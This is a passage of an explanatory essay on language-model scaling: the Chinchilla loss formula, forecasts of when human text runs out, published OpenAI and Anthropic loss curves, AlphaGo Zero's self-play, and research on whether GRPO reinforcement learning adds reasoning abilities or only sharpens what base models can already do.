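Some of these experiments suggest that more data can improve depth. In small tests on a moving point, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the data more than halved the remaining error in a network's internal map of positions. But the gains shrank as the data grew, and dividing space into fewer intervals helped far more. The clock-arithmetic networks gained depth from more training on the same examples. None of these studies shows that a language model's understanding gets deeper just from reading more.

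The content of the extra text probably matters more than the amount. A network that predicts orbits using ellipses would be unlikely to change its method after training on another 10 million elliptical orbits, but it might after training on simulations of three heavy bodies pulling on one another, because their paths are usually not ellipses and Kepler's method would fail.

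## What more text buys and how much text is left

Ordinary text is much more varied than simulated orbits, and more of it has reliably lowered the loss. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how reliably by training more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the losses with a formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

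Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

$E$ estimates the entropy of the text, which no model's loss can get below. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited sample of text. Researchers often call this the Chinchilla formula, after a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16, which, added to $E$, give a loss of 1.94.

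Both terms shrink slowly. Doubling the text removes 18 percent of the data term, and halving that term takes about 12 times as much text. Ten times as much text would have lowered Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.86. That reduction may be worth more than it sounds, as with the share-price forecaster's small edge.

The constants describe one kind of network, trained in one way on one mixture of text, and a better training method or mixture would change them. The formula also doesn't predict which abilities a model gains as its loss falls.

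### How much text a larger model could save

Because the size and data terms are added together, a bigger network can only partly make up for a shortage of text. Patel relies on this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to question whether models 20 times larger would learn from as little text as people do. The factor of 20 comes from comparing the human brain's about 100 trillion synapses with the roughly 5 trillion parameters he estimates frontier models have.

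The formula gives a way to check. The cost of training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. At the cheapest combination for a given loss, developers can't gain by moving a little computation from text to size or back, which means that

$$a\,\frac{A}{N^a} = b\,\frac{B}{D^b}$$

The size term is therefore $b/a$ times the data term, and the two together come to $(1+b/a)\,B/D^b$. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it can reach the same loss with a data term as large as that whole sum. If it needs $D'$ tokens, then

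$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b} = 1.82^{\,3.57} \approx 8.5$$

An infinitely large model would cut the text needed by a factor of about 8.5. Patel estimates the factor at about 10 and says other constants would lead to the same conclusion. For example, if both exponents were 0.35, the factor would be about 7.

The starting ratio of text to model size matters more. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers who want a model that is cheap to run may now use 2,000, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). At that ratio, a model with 8 billion parameters is trained on 16 trillion tokens. Most of its avoidable loss comes from its small size, so an infinitely large model could match it with about a fifty-eighth of the text.

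Even that is far from the human figure. DeepSeek's larger model trained on 165,000 times as many tokens as Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood. Dividing that ratio by 8.5 leaves about 19,000, and dividing it by 58 still leaves nearly 3,000. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

He may be right, but the comparison mixes two measures. The formula is about predicting tokens, and people are worse at that than small GPT-2 models. OpenAI trained those models on about 40 gigabytes of web text, or roughly 10 billion tokens, which is only 50 times Patel's human total. Judged by loss alone, the human advantage in sample efficiency would be closer to 50-fold than 165,000-fold, and it might be even smaller.

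People's real advantage is in learning skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that even counting the previous 16 years of physical experience, the teenager needs at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla did. He adds that evolution can't explain all of this difference, because an educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to pick up a new programming language, while a pretrained model still needs a huge number of examples for each new skill.

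The human example is good evidence that a learner could acquire reasoning and practical skills from far less text. It doesn't show that a model could keep its breadth of factual knowledge, because 200 million tokens can't contain most of what is in 33 trillion, however efficiently the model learns.

Inefficient learning also matters less for a model than for a person. Someone who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent developer would run out of time. A company can train a model on all of that code once and then run billions of sessions with the result. Poor sample efficiency is therefore a barrier to high ability only where data is scarce, either because the supply has run out or because few people have written about the skill.

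### How much human text is left

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text exists from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. That gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate for 2024, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, was 510 trillion.

| Source | Estimated tokens (trillions) | 95% range |
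|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Web pages indexed by search engines | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including unindexed pages | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, converted to equivalent text | 300 | not given |
| Video, converted to equivalent text | 1,350 | not given |

They estimated the figure for the whole web differently, from the number of internet users and how much each one writes. It is best treated as an upper bound, because developers can't collect much of what people write on private or unindexed pages.

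Much of the text on the indexed web is junk. Villalobos and colleagues think that, once duplicates are removed, developers can train on only 10 to 40 percent of it without hurting the model. But developers can use good text more than once, which the researchers treat as multiplying the supply by three to five. These two effects roughly cancel out, leaving an effective supply of about 400 trillion tokens.

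The largest training sets at the time had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, so the median forecast was that the text would run out in 2028. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens in 2026 fit that forecast fairly well. Growing from 33 trillion to the full supply of 400 trillion would take 2.9 years at the same rate, or 1.9 years at Epoch AI's faster rate of 3.7, so the text would run out in 2028 or 2029.

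Since the forecast assumes that training sets grow exponentially, even large errors in the estimated supply of text don't change the date much. The top of the range for the indexed web is 16 times the bottom, but training sets growing by a factor of 2.4 a year would cover that difference in just over three years. New writing delays the date even less. According to Kim and colleagues, the amount of web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the computing power that developers use for pretraining quadruples.

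The assumption of steady growth is the weakest part of the forecast. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less pretraining computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, partly because it was short of chips and partly because training models to reason improved them with less computation. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations each. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a model trained on the whole effective supply of text, at the usual ratio of text to model size, would need about $5\times10^{28}$, or 500 times as many. A smaller model could train on more text with the same computation, but companies training on this scale may have more time before they run out of text than the forecast implies.

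Under the Chinchilla formula, going from 33 trillion to 400 trillion tokens would reduce the data term from 0.067 to 0.033. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond the amounts of text that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, but it suggests that running out of text would deprive developers of a modest improvement in prediction rather than most of what pretraining offers. Whether a model would also miss out on important abilities depends on how much ability comes with each small drop in loss.

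### Learning more from the same text

One response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. Villalobos and colleagues cite work by Muennighoff and others, who found that repeating text or adding computer code could make up for having up to three quarters less text. But the benefit of repetition shrinks with each pass. The fitted curve implied that repetition could at best make a dataset as useful as one 15 times its size, but reaching that would take so many passes that Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at five times.

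Kim and colleagues at Stanford tested a more extreme case. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's estimate for a person, but set no limit on computation. With standard methods, extra computation soon stopped helping. After too many passes over the text, the network fitted it so closely that it got worse at predicting new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The factor of 8.5 for an infinitely large model therefore assumes a training method that can use the extra size without this overfitting.

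Much of the problem went away when they penalised large weights about 30 times more heavily than usual. The same kind of penalty pushed the clock-arithmetic networks from memorised answers to a general method, although Kim and colleagues measured only the loss and test scores, not how their networks worked inside. With the stronger penalty, larger models were always better, and their losses closely followed

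$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where $N$ is in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times Hoffmann's 0.34, which means that size helps much faster but also runs out much sooner. A model with 300 million parameters has a predicted loss of 3.60, one with 1.4 billion has 3.47, and no model trained this way on the same text could go below 3.43.

They could lower the loss further by training several networks separately and combining their predictions. Three networks of 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the limit for a single network of any size. Kim and colleagues think this is probably because the text contains more useful patterns than one network tends to learn, and separately trained networks learn different ones. This is similar to how a model can average out the errors of many authors, except that here every network had the same text. As the number of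 networks grew, the predicted loss approached 3.34, or 3.27 when each network made more passes over the text with a weaker penalty.

With all these methods combined, training on 200 million tokens worked as well as ordinary training on about a billion, or 5.17 times as much text. The researchers also trained a single network to copy a group of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the group's advantage at an eighth of the size. When they trained an already pretrained model further on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

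These savings are large, but if training sets kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, making text go 5.17 times as far would delay a shortage by less than two years. Most of the gap between models and people would also remain. Even with a generous combined saving of 44 times, from multiplying 5.17 by the 8.5 for infinite size, DeepSeek's model would have needed nearly 4,000 times Patel's human total. A loss of 3.27 means a perplexity of about 26, so a network limited to a person's share of text is still a poor predictor.

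Kim and colleagues predict that the saving will persist with more text. This is a long extrapolation, because most of their experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth as much text as DeepSeek. But they found these improvements by adjusting fairly ordinary methods, in a setting that researchers had mostly ignored because they assumed there would always be more text. So there are probably more improvements to find.

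### What OpenAI's losses have bought

Leading developers used to keep their models' losses secret. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. He links GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 with fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came at losses below 0.8. OpenAI staff had been giving their models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and when they switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began solving one after another.

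The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that a compression program using the newer model could store the same text in 23 percent less space, if both models split it into tokens in the same way. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if the published figures don't correct for this, they may understate how much prediction improved between those two models.

The test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company keeps out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on this measure most, but acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on little code. Newer models may also do better partly because they have learned newer programming tools and conventions. These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because code is much more predictable than ordinary prose.

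Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code either. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 removed a third of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.3, but 59 percent if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects that, as models approach the minimum, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in intelligence. That is plausible, since the remaining errors should be the hardest to remove, but his figures aren't enough to confirm it.

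In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree not to train past certain loss levels until they can monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that a limit on loss alone would miss much of what makes models capable.

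### Equal losses, unequal abilities

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects that it doesn't reflect later training. To show how much that matters, he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

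| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length, and they score much higher than GPT-4o even though their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. On Anthropic's own test, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

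Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee a minimum level of capability but sets no maximum. The table fits that fairly well. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are the closest to a like-for-like comparison, because OpenAI hadn't given either model the reasoning training it gave o1. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was ten points higher. Some of those ten points may come from improvements OpenAI made to its later training in the months between the two models.

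Anthropic also published its losses, measured on different text and in different units. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that they fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The drop was 0.034 in the first 23 months and 0.054 in the next 21, so Anthropic's progress also sped up, but much less than OpenAI's.

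Loss doesn't perfectly predict scores among the newest models either. An unreleased Claude from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, had a higher loss of 0.243 but scored 177.4. The difference in scores is small, but it suggests the mismatch wasn't just a one-off result of companies adding reasoning training in 2024.

### Does lower loss cause new abilities?

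The loss is only a measurement, so it can't cause anything. But the changes that lower it, such as more text, a larger network or a better way of training, might also produce new abilities. Or the abilities might come mostly from other work done in the same years.

The best controlled evidence comes from small models. Kim and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed only how they trained on it. Their best group of networks had a lower loss than their best standard model and averaged 9 percent higher on three tests of science questions and everyday reasoning. They used no reinforcement learning, so the changes that improved prediction must have raised the scores. But these tests are very easy by current standards, and the result can't show that the same holds for research mathematics.

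For mathematics, Pachocki's evidence is mainly the timing. OpenAI had tried earlier models on open problems, and had trained those models to reason too, but the breakthroughs came suddenly after a change of model. Better pretraining is a reasonable explanation, but the new model presumably also had newer reinforcement learning and could use more computation on each problem. Almost everything improves together across one company's successive models, so any measure that fell steadily would seem to predict the breakthroughs.

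Pachocki himself stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. An unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 has already reached 0.732, according to 机器之心. If the loss kept falling at the rate that Cotra and Denain found, OpenAI would reach that range in early 2027. One could test his view by naming some abilities before then and seeing whether they appear.

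The abrupt changes in how fast loss falls and benchmark scores rise are harder to explain if lower loss is the main source of new abilities. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, even though its models' loss was barely falling then. When the loss started falling seven times as fast in 2026, the scores didn't speed up to match.

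*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, describes an explanation that METR researchers have suggested. Models differ in how well they predict each token and in how well they use a long written answer. Progress in using long answers could raise benchmark scores while the loss stays flat, because benchmarks let a model write a lot before it settles on an answer. If that progress slowed in 2026 just as progress in prediction sped up, overall scores could have kept rising at a steady rate.

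This fits OpenAI's history, but the METR researchers offer it only as a hypothesis. Index scores also have no natural unit, so equal drops in loss need not bring equal gains in score. Still, if smaller reductions in loss do bring larger gains near the floor, as Pachocki expects, the rise in scores should have sped up in 2026 even more than the fall in loss did.

Better prediction probably contributes to new abilities without determining them. Later training can probably achieve more with a base model that has a lower loss, but it can also produce very different results from base models that predict equally well.

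### More text, better text, larger models or better methods

The published curves combine at least four kinds of improvement, and only one of them, training on more text, necessarily uses up more human writing. In the Chinchilla formula, more text increases $D$ and a larger model increases $N$. Better-chosen text and better methods change the constants, so the same amounts of text and computation give a lower loss.

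Choosing text well can matter more than having more of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a team that started with web text others had already filtered and got its best results after discarding half of it. Another team trained a model on carefully filtered web pages, and it did better than models trained on collections assembled by hand. But the stricter the filter, the sooner developers run out of text that passes it.

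Patel thinks better and broader data explains most recent progress, and doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. Companies now pay hundreds of specialists per skill to write examples and marking guides for tasks as specific as polishing a Word document. His main evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that competitors can collect data by questioning a public model but can't copy its training methods that way, so data must be what matters.

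That argument is only suggestive, since methods also spread when companies publish papers or researchers change jobs. Anthropic gives the opposite account. Faisal reports Kaplan's view that algorithms have improved faster than computing power has grown, which would explain how most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below $10^{26}$ operations. Part of the disagreement may be about terms, since a program that picks out the best tenth of the web could be called an improvement in either data or method.

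Increasing size alone has had mixed results. Transformer reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. But on Anthropic's broader index, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and that Claude model scores 133. The larger model may have been more capable overall but worse at the work customers cared about most. Transformer also reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that it was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

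Pachocki attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mostly to long-running research and investment in computing power, and only in small part to AI systems helping with the work. He doesn't say how much came from additional text. Villalobos and colleagues thought human text might run out as early as 2026, but OpenAI's prediction loss fell fastest that year, so any shortage had not yet slowed improvement in prediction.

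However, code may be one of the last areas to show a shortage of text, because developers can generate and test new programs. They can't do that with eyewitness accounts of a war or doctors' notes on a rare disease, so a similar curve for history or medicine would test the supply limit better than one measured on OpenAI's codebase.

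## Learning from outcomes instead of human examples

A model can learn to program by running its own code and checking whether it works, without copying a human programmer. The board game Go provides the clearest evidence of how far such learning can get, because DeepMind built one program that started from human games and another that trained without them.

### Two ways to learn Go

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe AlphaGo, which began by imitating people. They trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. The network was right 57 percent of the time on positions it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier program.

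They then trained a copy of this network by reinforcement learning, having it play against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy's moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the network that only imitated people.

Self-play also made up for a shortage of data. AlphaGo used a second network to estimate who was winning. When the researchers trained this network on human games, it memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the two errors became almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

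To choose a move, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, with one network suggesting moves and the other judging the resulting positions. The imitation network was better at suggesting moves for the search, although it was the weaker player. The researchers thought this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The full program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

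AlphaGo Zero used no human games at all. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it started with random weights and therefore played at random. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This search usually found a better move than the network's first choice, so training adjusted the network to agree with the search and to predict the winner. A better network then made the search stronger, which made the next games better to learn from. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss for each position was

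$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

Here $z$ is the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), $v$ is the result the network predicted, $\pi_a$ is the probability the search gave to move $a$, and $p_a$ is the probability the network gave it. The last term is the same kind of penalty that pretraining uses, except that the network learns to predict its own search instead of a human author.

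After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days.

| Program | Learned from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
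| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher should win about 75 percent of the time. AlphaGo Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, and AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. DeepMind (2017) called AlphaGo Zero "arguably the strongest Go player in history".

AlphaGo Master used almost the same learning method but started from human games, so the human start seems to have given it no lasting advantage. It also used hand-designed features, which may account for some of the difference. To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human moves. It correctly predicted 54.3 percent of moves in professional games, compared with 49 percent for the self-taught network of the same size. Yet the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within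 a day of starting from random play.

AlphaGo Zero trained without any human games, yet it chose the same move as professional players about half the time. It rediscovered standard sequences of corner moves that people had worked out over centuries, and later chose new variations over them. But it learned in a different order from people, and took a long time to learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human beginners pick up early.

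### What a game provides

AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but people gave it the exact rules of Go. The rules let it work out the result of any sequence of moves without playing it against anyone, and bad moves used up only computing time. It played 4.9 million games in three days because DeepMind ran many at once. At 0.4 seconds a move and 200 moves a game, playing them one at a time would have taken about 12 years.

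The rules used in training also determined the winner with certainty. Under the scoring rules people normally use, the result can be unclear if the players stop before settling who controls which areas of the board, so DeepMind used a stricter rule that gives every final position a definite score.

Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent always matches the network's skill. Even when two players move at random, one of them wins, so the network could learn from its first game. Its opponent then improved at the same rate, so games never became hopeless or trivial. A hard mathematical problem doesn't adjust to a model's ability, and a model that produced random tokens could try for longer than the age of the universe without writing a valid proof.

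### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton want AI to learn from the world the way AlphaGo Zero learned from playing Go. In 2025 they wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". They also thought that no fixed method of generating synthetic data would be enough, because an improving model would outgrow it. Data from the model's own experience can become more demanding as the model gets better.

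"Welcome to the Era of Experience," by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes systems that pursue goals over months or years and learn from grounded rewards, which are based on measured results. An expert might judge a cake by reading the recipe, but a grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a system designing materials could learn from measurements of their strength. To keep a system from pursuing one measurement at the expense of everything else, a separate network would choose which measurements mattered for the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction would correct that choice over time.

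Their claim about a slowdown now looks wrong, at least for prediction, because OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026, though it isn't clear how much of that came from human text. But their argument that a system can surpass its teachers by learning from experience doesn't depend on the slowdown.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why language is harder than Go for reinforcement learning. A Go player has at most 362 options on each turn, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion options for the next two tokens alone. A model that began by writing random text would almost never earn a reward, so language models have to start from pretraining on human writing. Pretraining makes some success possible but may also limit what the model explores, because most attempts that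 stray far from familiar text are nonsense and earn nothing.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge another difficulty, which is that real-world outcomes can take a long time to arrive. A computer can play millions of games in a few days, but it can't speed up a drug trial to match. They think this delay might usefully slow any attempt by AI systems to improve themselves.

### How a language model learns from a verifier

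In the recent experiments, the most common form of this training for language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

The model receives a problem and writes a group of solutions, for example 16. They differ because the program picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. A verifier gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each solution's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards in the group:

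$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the solution's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in solutions with a negative one. It also limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. The updated model then writes the solutions to the next set of problems.

If four of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right solution has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87 and the others have −0.26. Training therefore reinforces a right solution much more strongly when right solutions are rare.

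The verifier in this example checks only the final answer, so training makes sound steps in failed solutions less likely and mistakes in solutions that reach the right answer anyway more likely. These errors should mostly average out over many attempts, because sound steps appear more often in solutions that succeed.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, and the reward doesn't depend on how well any person has solved it, so the best-author limit doesn't obviously apply to this kind of training. People still usually choose the problems and often work out the answers that the verifier uses. A proof checker removes the need for an answer key, but someone or something still has to supply statements worth proving.

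### When every attempt fails

If all 16 solutions are wrong, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. The model learns nothing from the problem, however much computation it used. It also learns nothing if all 16 are right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every solution is wrong, training gets no signal from the problems that would extend the model's abilities most.

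If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that a group of $G$ tries includes at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

| How often the model succeeds | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 1,000 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 try in 10 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 1 try in 1,000 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 1 try in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.1% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

The number of tries a model needs for each success depends on its success rate, not on the size of the groups. At a rate of one in 1,000, it needs 1,000 tries on average, whether it makes them in one group or in 63 groups of about 16. Giving the model problems it can sometimes solve, or starting with a model that succeeds more often, reduces the number of tries needed.

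This suggests one way better pretraining could lead to new abilities. Suppose one base model solves a type of problem once in a million tries, and its successor solves it once in 1,000. Both would score close to zero on a single-attempt test. But with groups of 16 attempts, the newer model would produce a correct solution to learn from about 1,000 times as often. A modest improvement in prediction could then make a large difference after reinforcement learning, which might help explain why OpenAI's progress on open mathematical problems came so suddenly. It would also fit the very different abilities of models with almost equal losses, since those models had different amounts of reinforcement learning.

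### Does this training add abilities or bring them out?

If a model can learn only from solutions it already sometimes writes, reinforcement learning may just make it more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Pass@1 is the ordinary score, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

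Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 10 percent, and its pass@256 is almost 100 percent. After training, it solves one of the problems 90 percent of the time and never solves the other. The model is now better for anyone who wants a single answer, because its pass@1 has risen to 45 percent, but it can solve fewer problems, so its pass@256 has fallen to 50 percent.

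Yue and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly when they compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, using tests of mathematics, programming and questions about images. (For programming and images, the starting models had already had some other training after pretraining.) The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

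They also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, at least once in many attempts. A version trained on different problems solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can work out by reasoning.

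A model with enough attempts might solve a problem by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. To check whether the base model had done this, the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. After excluding one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution for five of the remaining six problems. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is practically impossible.

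The evidence that coverage shrinks is less solid than the evidence that it fails to grow. The table above is for GRPO, but in a comparison of six training methods, three ended with a pass@256 on new problems slightly above the base model's. The table also suggests that the model was overtrained on a small set of problems. Between steps 150 and 450, its pass@1 rose by 16 points on its training problems but by only 3 on new ones. Training on more varied problems might have reduced its coverage less.

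In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a solution the training changes. A base model with 4 billion parameters solved 10 percent of 120 AIME problems on a single attempt, and a trained version solved 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. These substitutions occurred at only about 4 percent of positions, but they raised the score to 18.4 percent, achieving nine tenths of the gain from training.

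Some of the changes were trivial. The trained model usually opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its score to 13.2 percent. The later changes mattered more. When the researchers kept that opening but used the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, the score reached only 14.7 percent. So the trained model's advantage came mostly from choosing different tokens, and only slightly from choosing less randomly.

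They also tested whether making the base model less random would be enough. Their method favoured whole solutions that were likely under the base model, much as a low temperature favours likely tokens. It helped on an easier mathematics test but not consistently on AIME, where it did no better overall than always taking the most likely token. That counts against the simplest version of the view that reinforcement learning only makes the base model's likely outputs more likely. But the base model could write the other 96 percent of a good solution once it had help with a few decisions, so it already had most of the skill.

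The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model alone. AlphaGo's designers had seen the same trade-off when the network that imitated people suggested better moves for the search than a stronger network did.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, that limit isn't a human one. A base model can combine ideas in ways that no author has, and some of its rare successes may be solutions that nobody has written. Reinforcement learning can find those solutions and train the model to produce them often. A high pass@256 is also only useful to someone who can tell which of the 256 answers is right. For everyone else, a model that gets the answer right the first time can do something that its base model can't.

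### Longer solutions and harder problems

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that making a model more reliable at small steps can give it new abilities, because a long solution is correct only if every step is. If a model gets each step right 30 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting five steps right is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24 percent. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70 percent, the chance rises to $0.7^5$, or about 17 percent.

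The researchers tested this with four invented systems of symbols, each following the rules of an algebraic structure, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. They used GRPO to train models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 12,800 problems that each needed a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five. After this training, the models could solve some longer problems that had previously seemed out of reach. Their success rates on the longer problems also correlated with the product of their success rates on the separate operations, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

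Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model gets. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails 128 times in a row. But a model with a success rate of 0.24 percent has a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries, and a 91 percent chance in 1,000. By Yue and colleagues' measure, the base model could already solve the five-step problem, given enough attempts.

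The disagreement matters less as solutions get longer. A model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time would complete 20 steps about once in 29 billion tries, too rarely for any test to detect. At 90 percent a step, it would succeed 12 percent of the time. The base model could already do each step sometimes, but the 20-step solution is new in practice. Research problems often need far more than 20 steps, so reinforcement learning probably extends what models can do mainly by making each step more reliable. This only works if the model already has some success at every kind of step. If a proof needs an idea that the model never produces, improving the other steps won't help.

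Wang and colleagues also found that training can weaken some skills. Training maximises the average reward, so it can improve a model's performance on common problems while making it worse at a few others. That would produce the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed, even in a model that had learned to solve longer problems.

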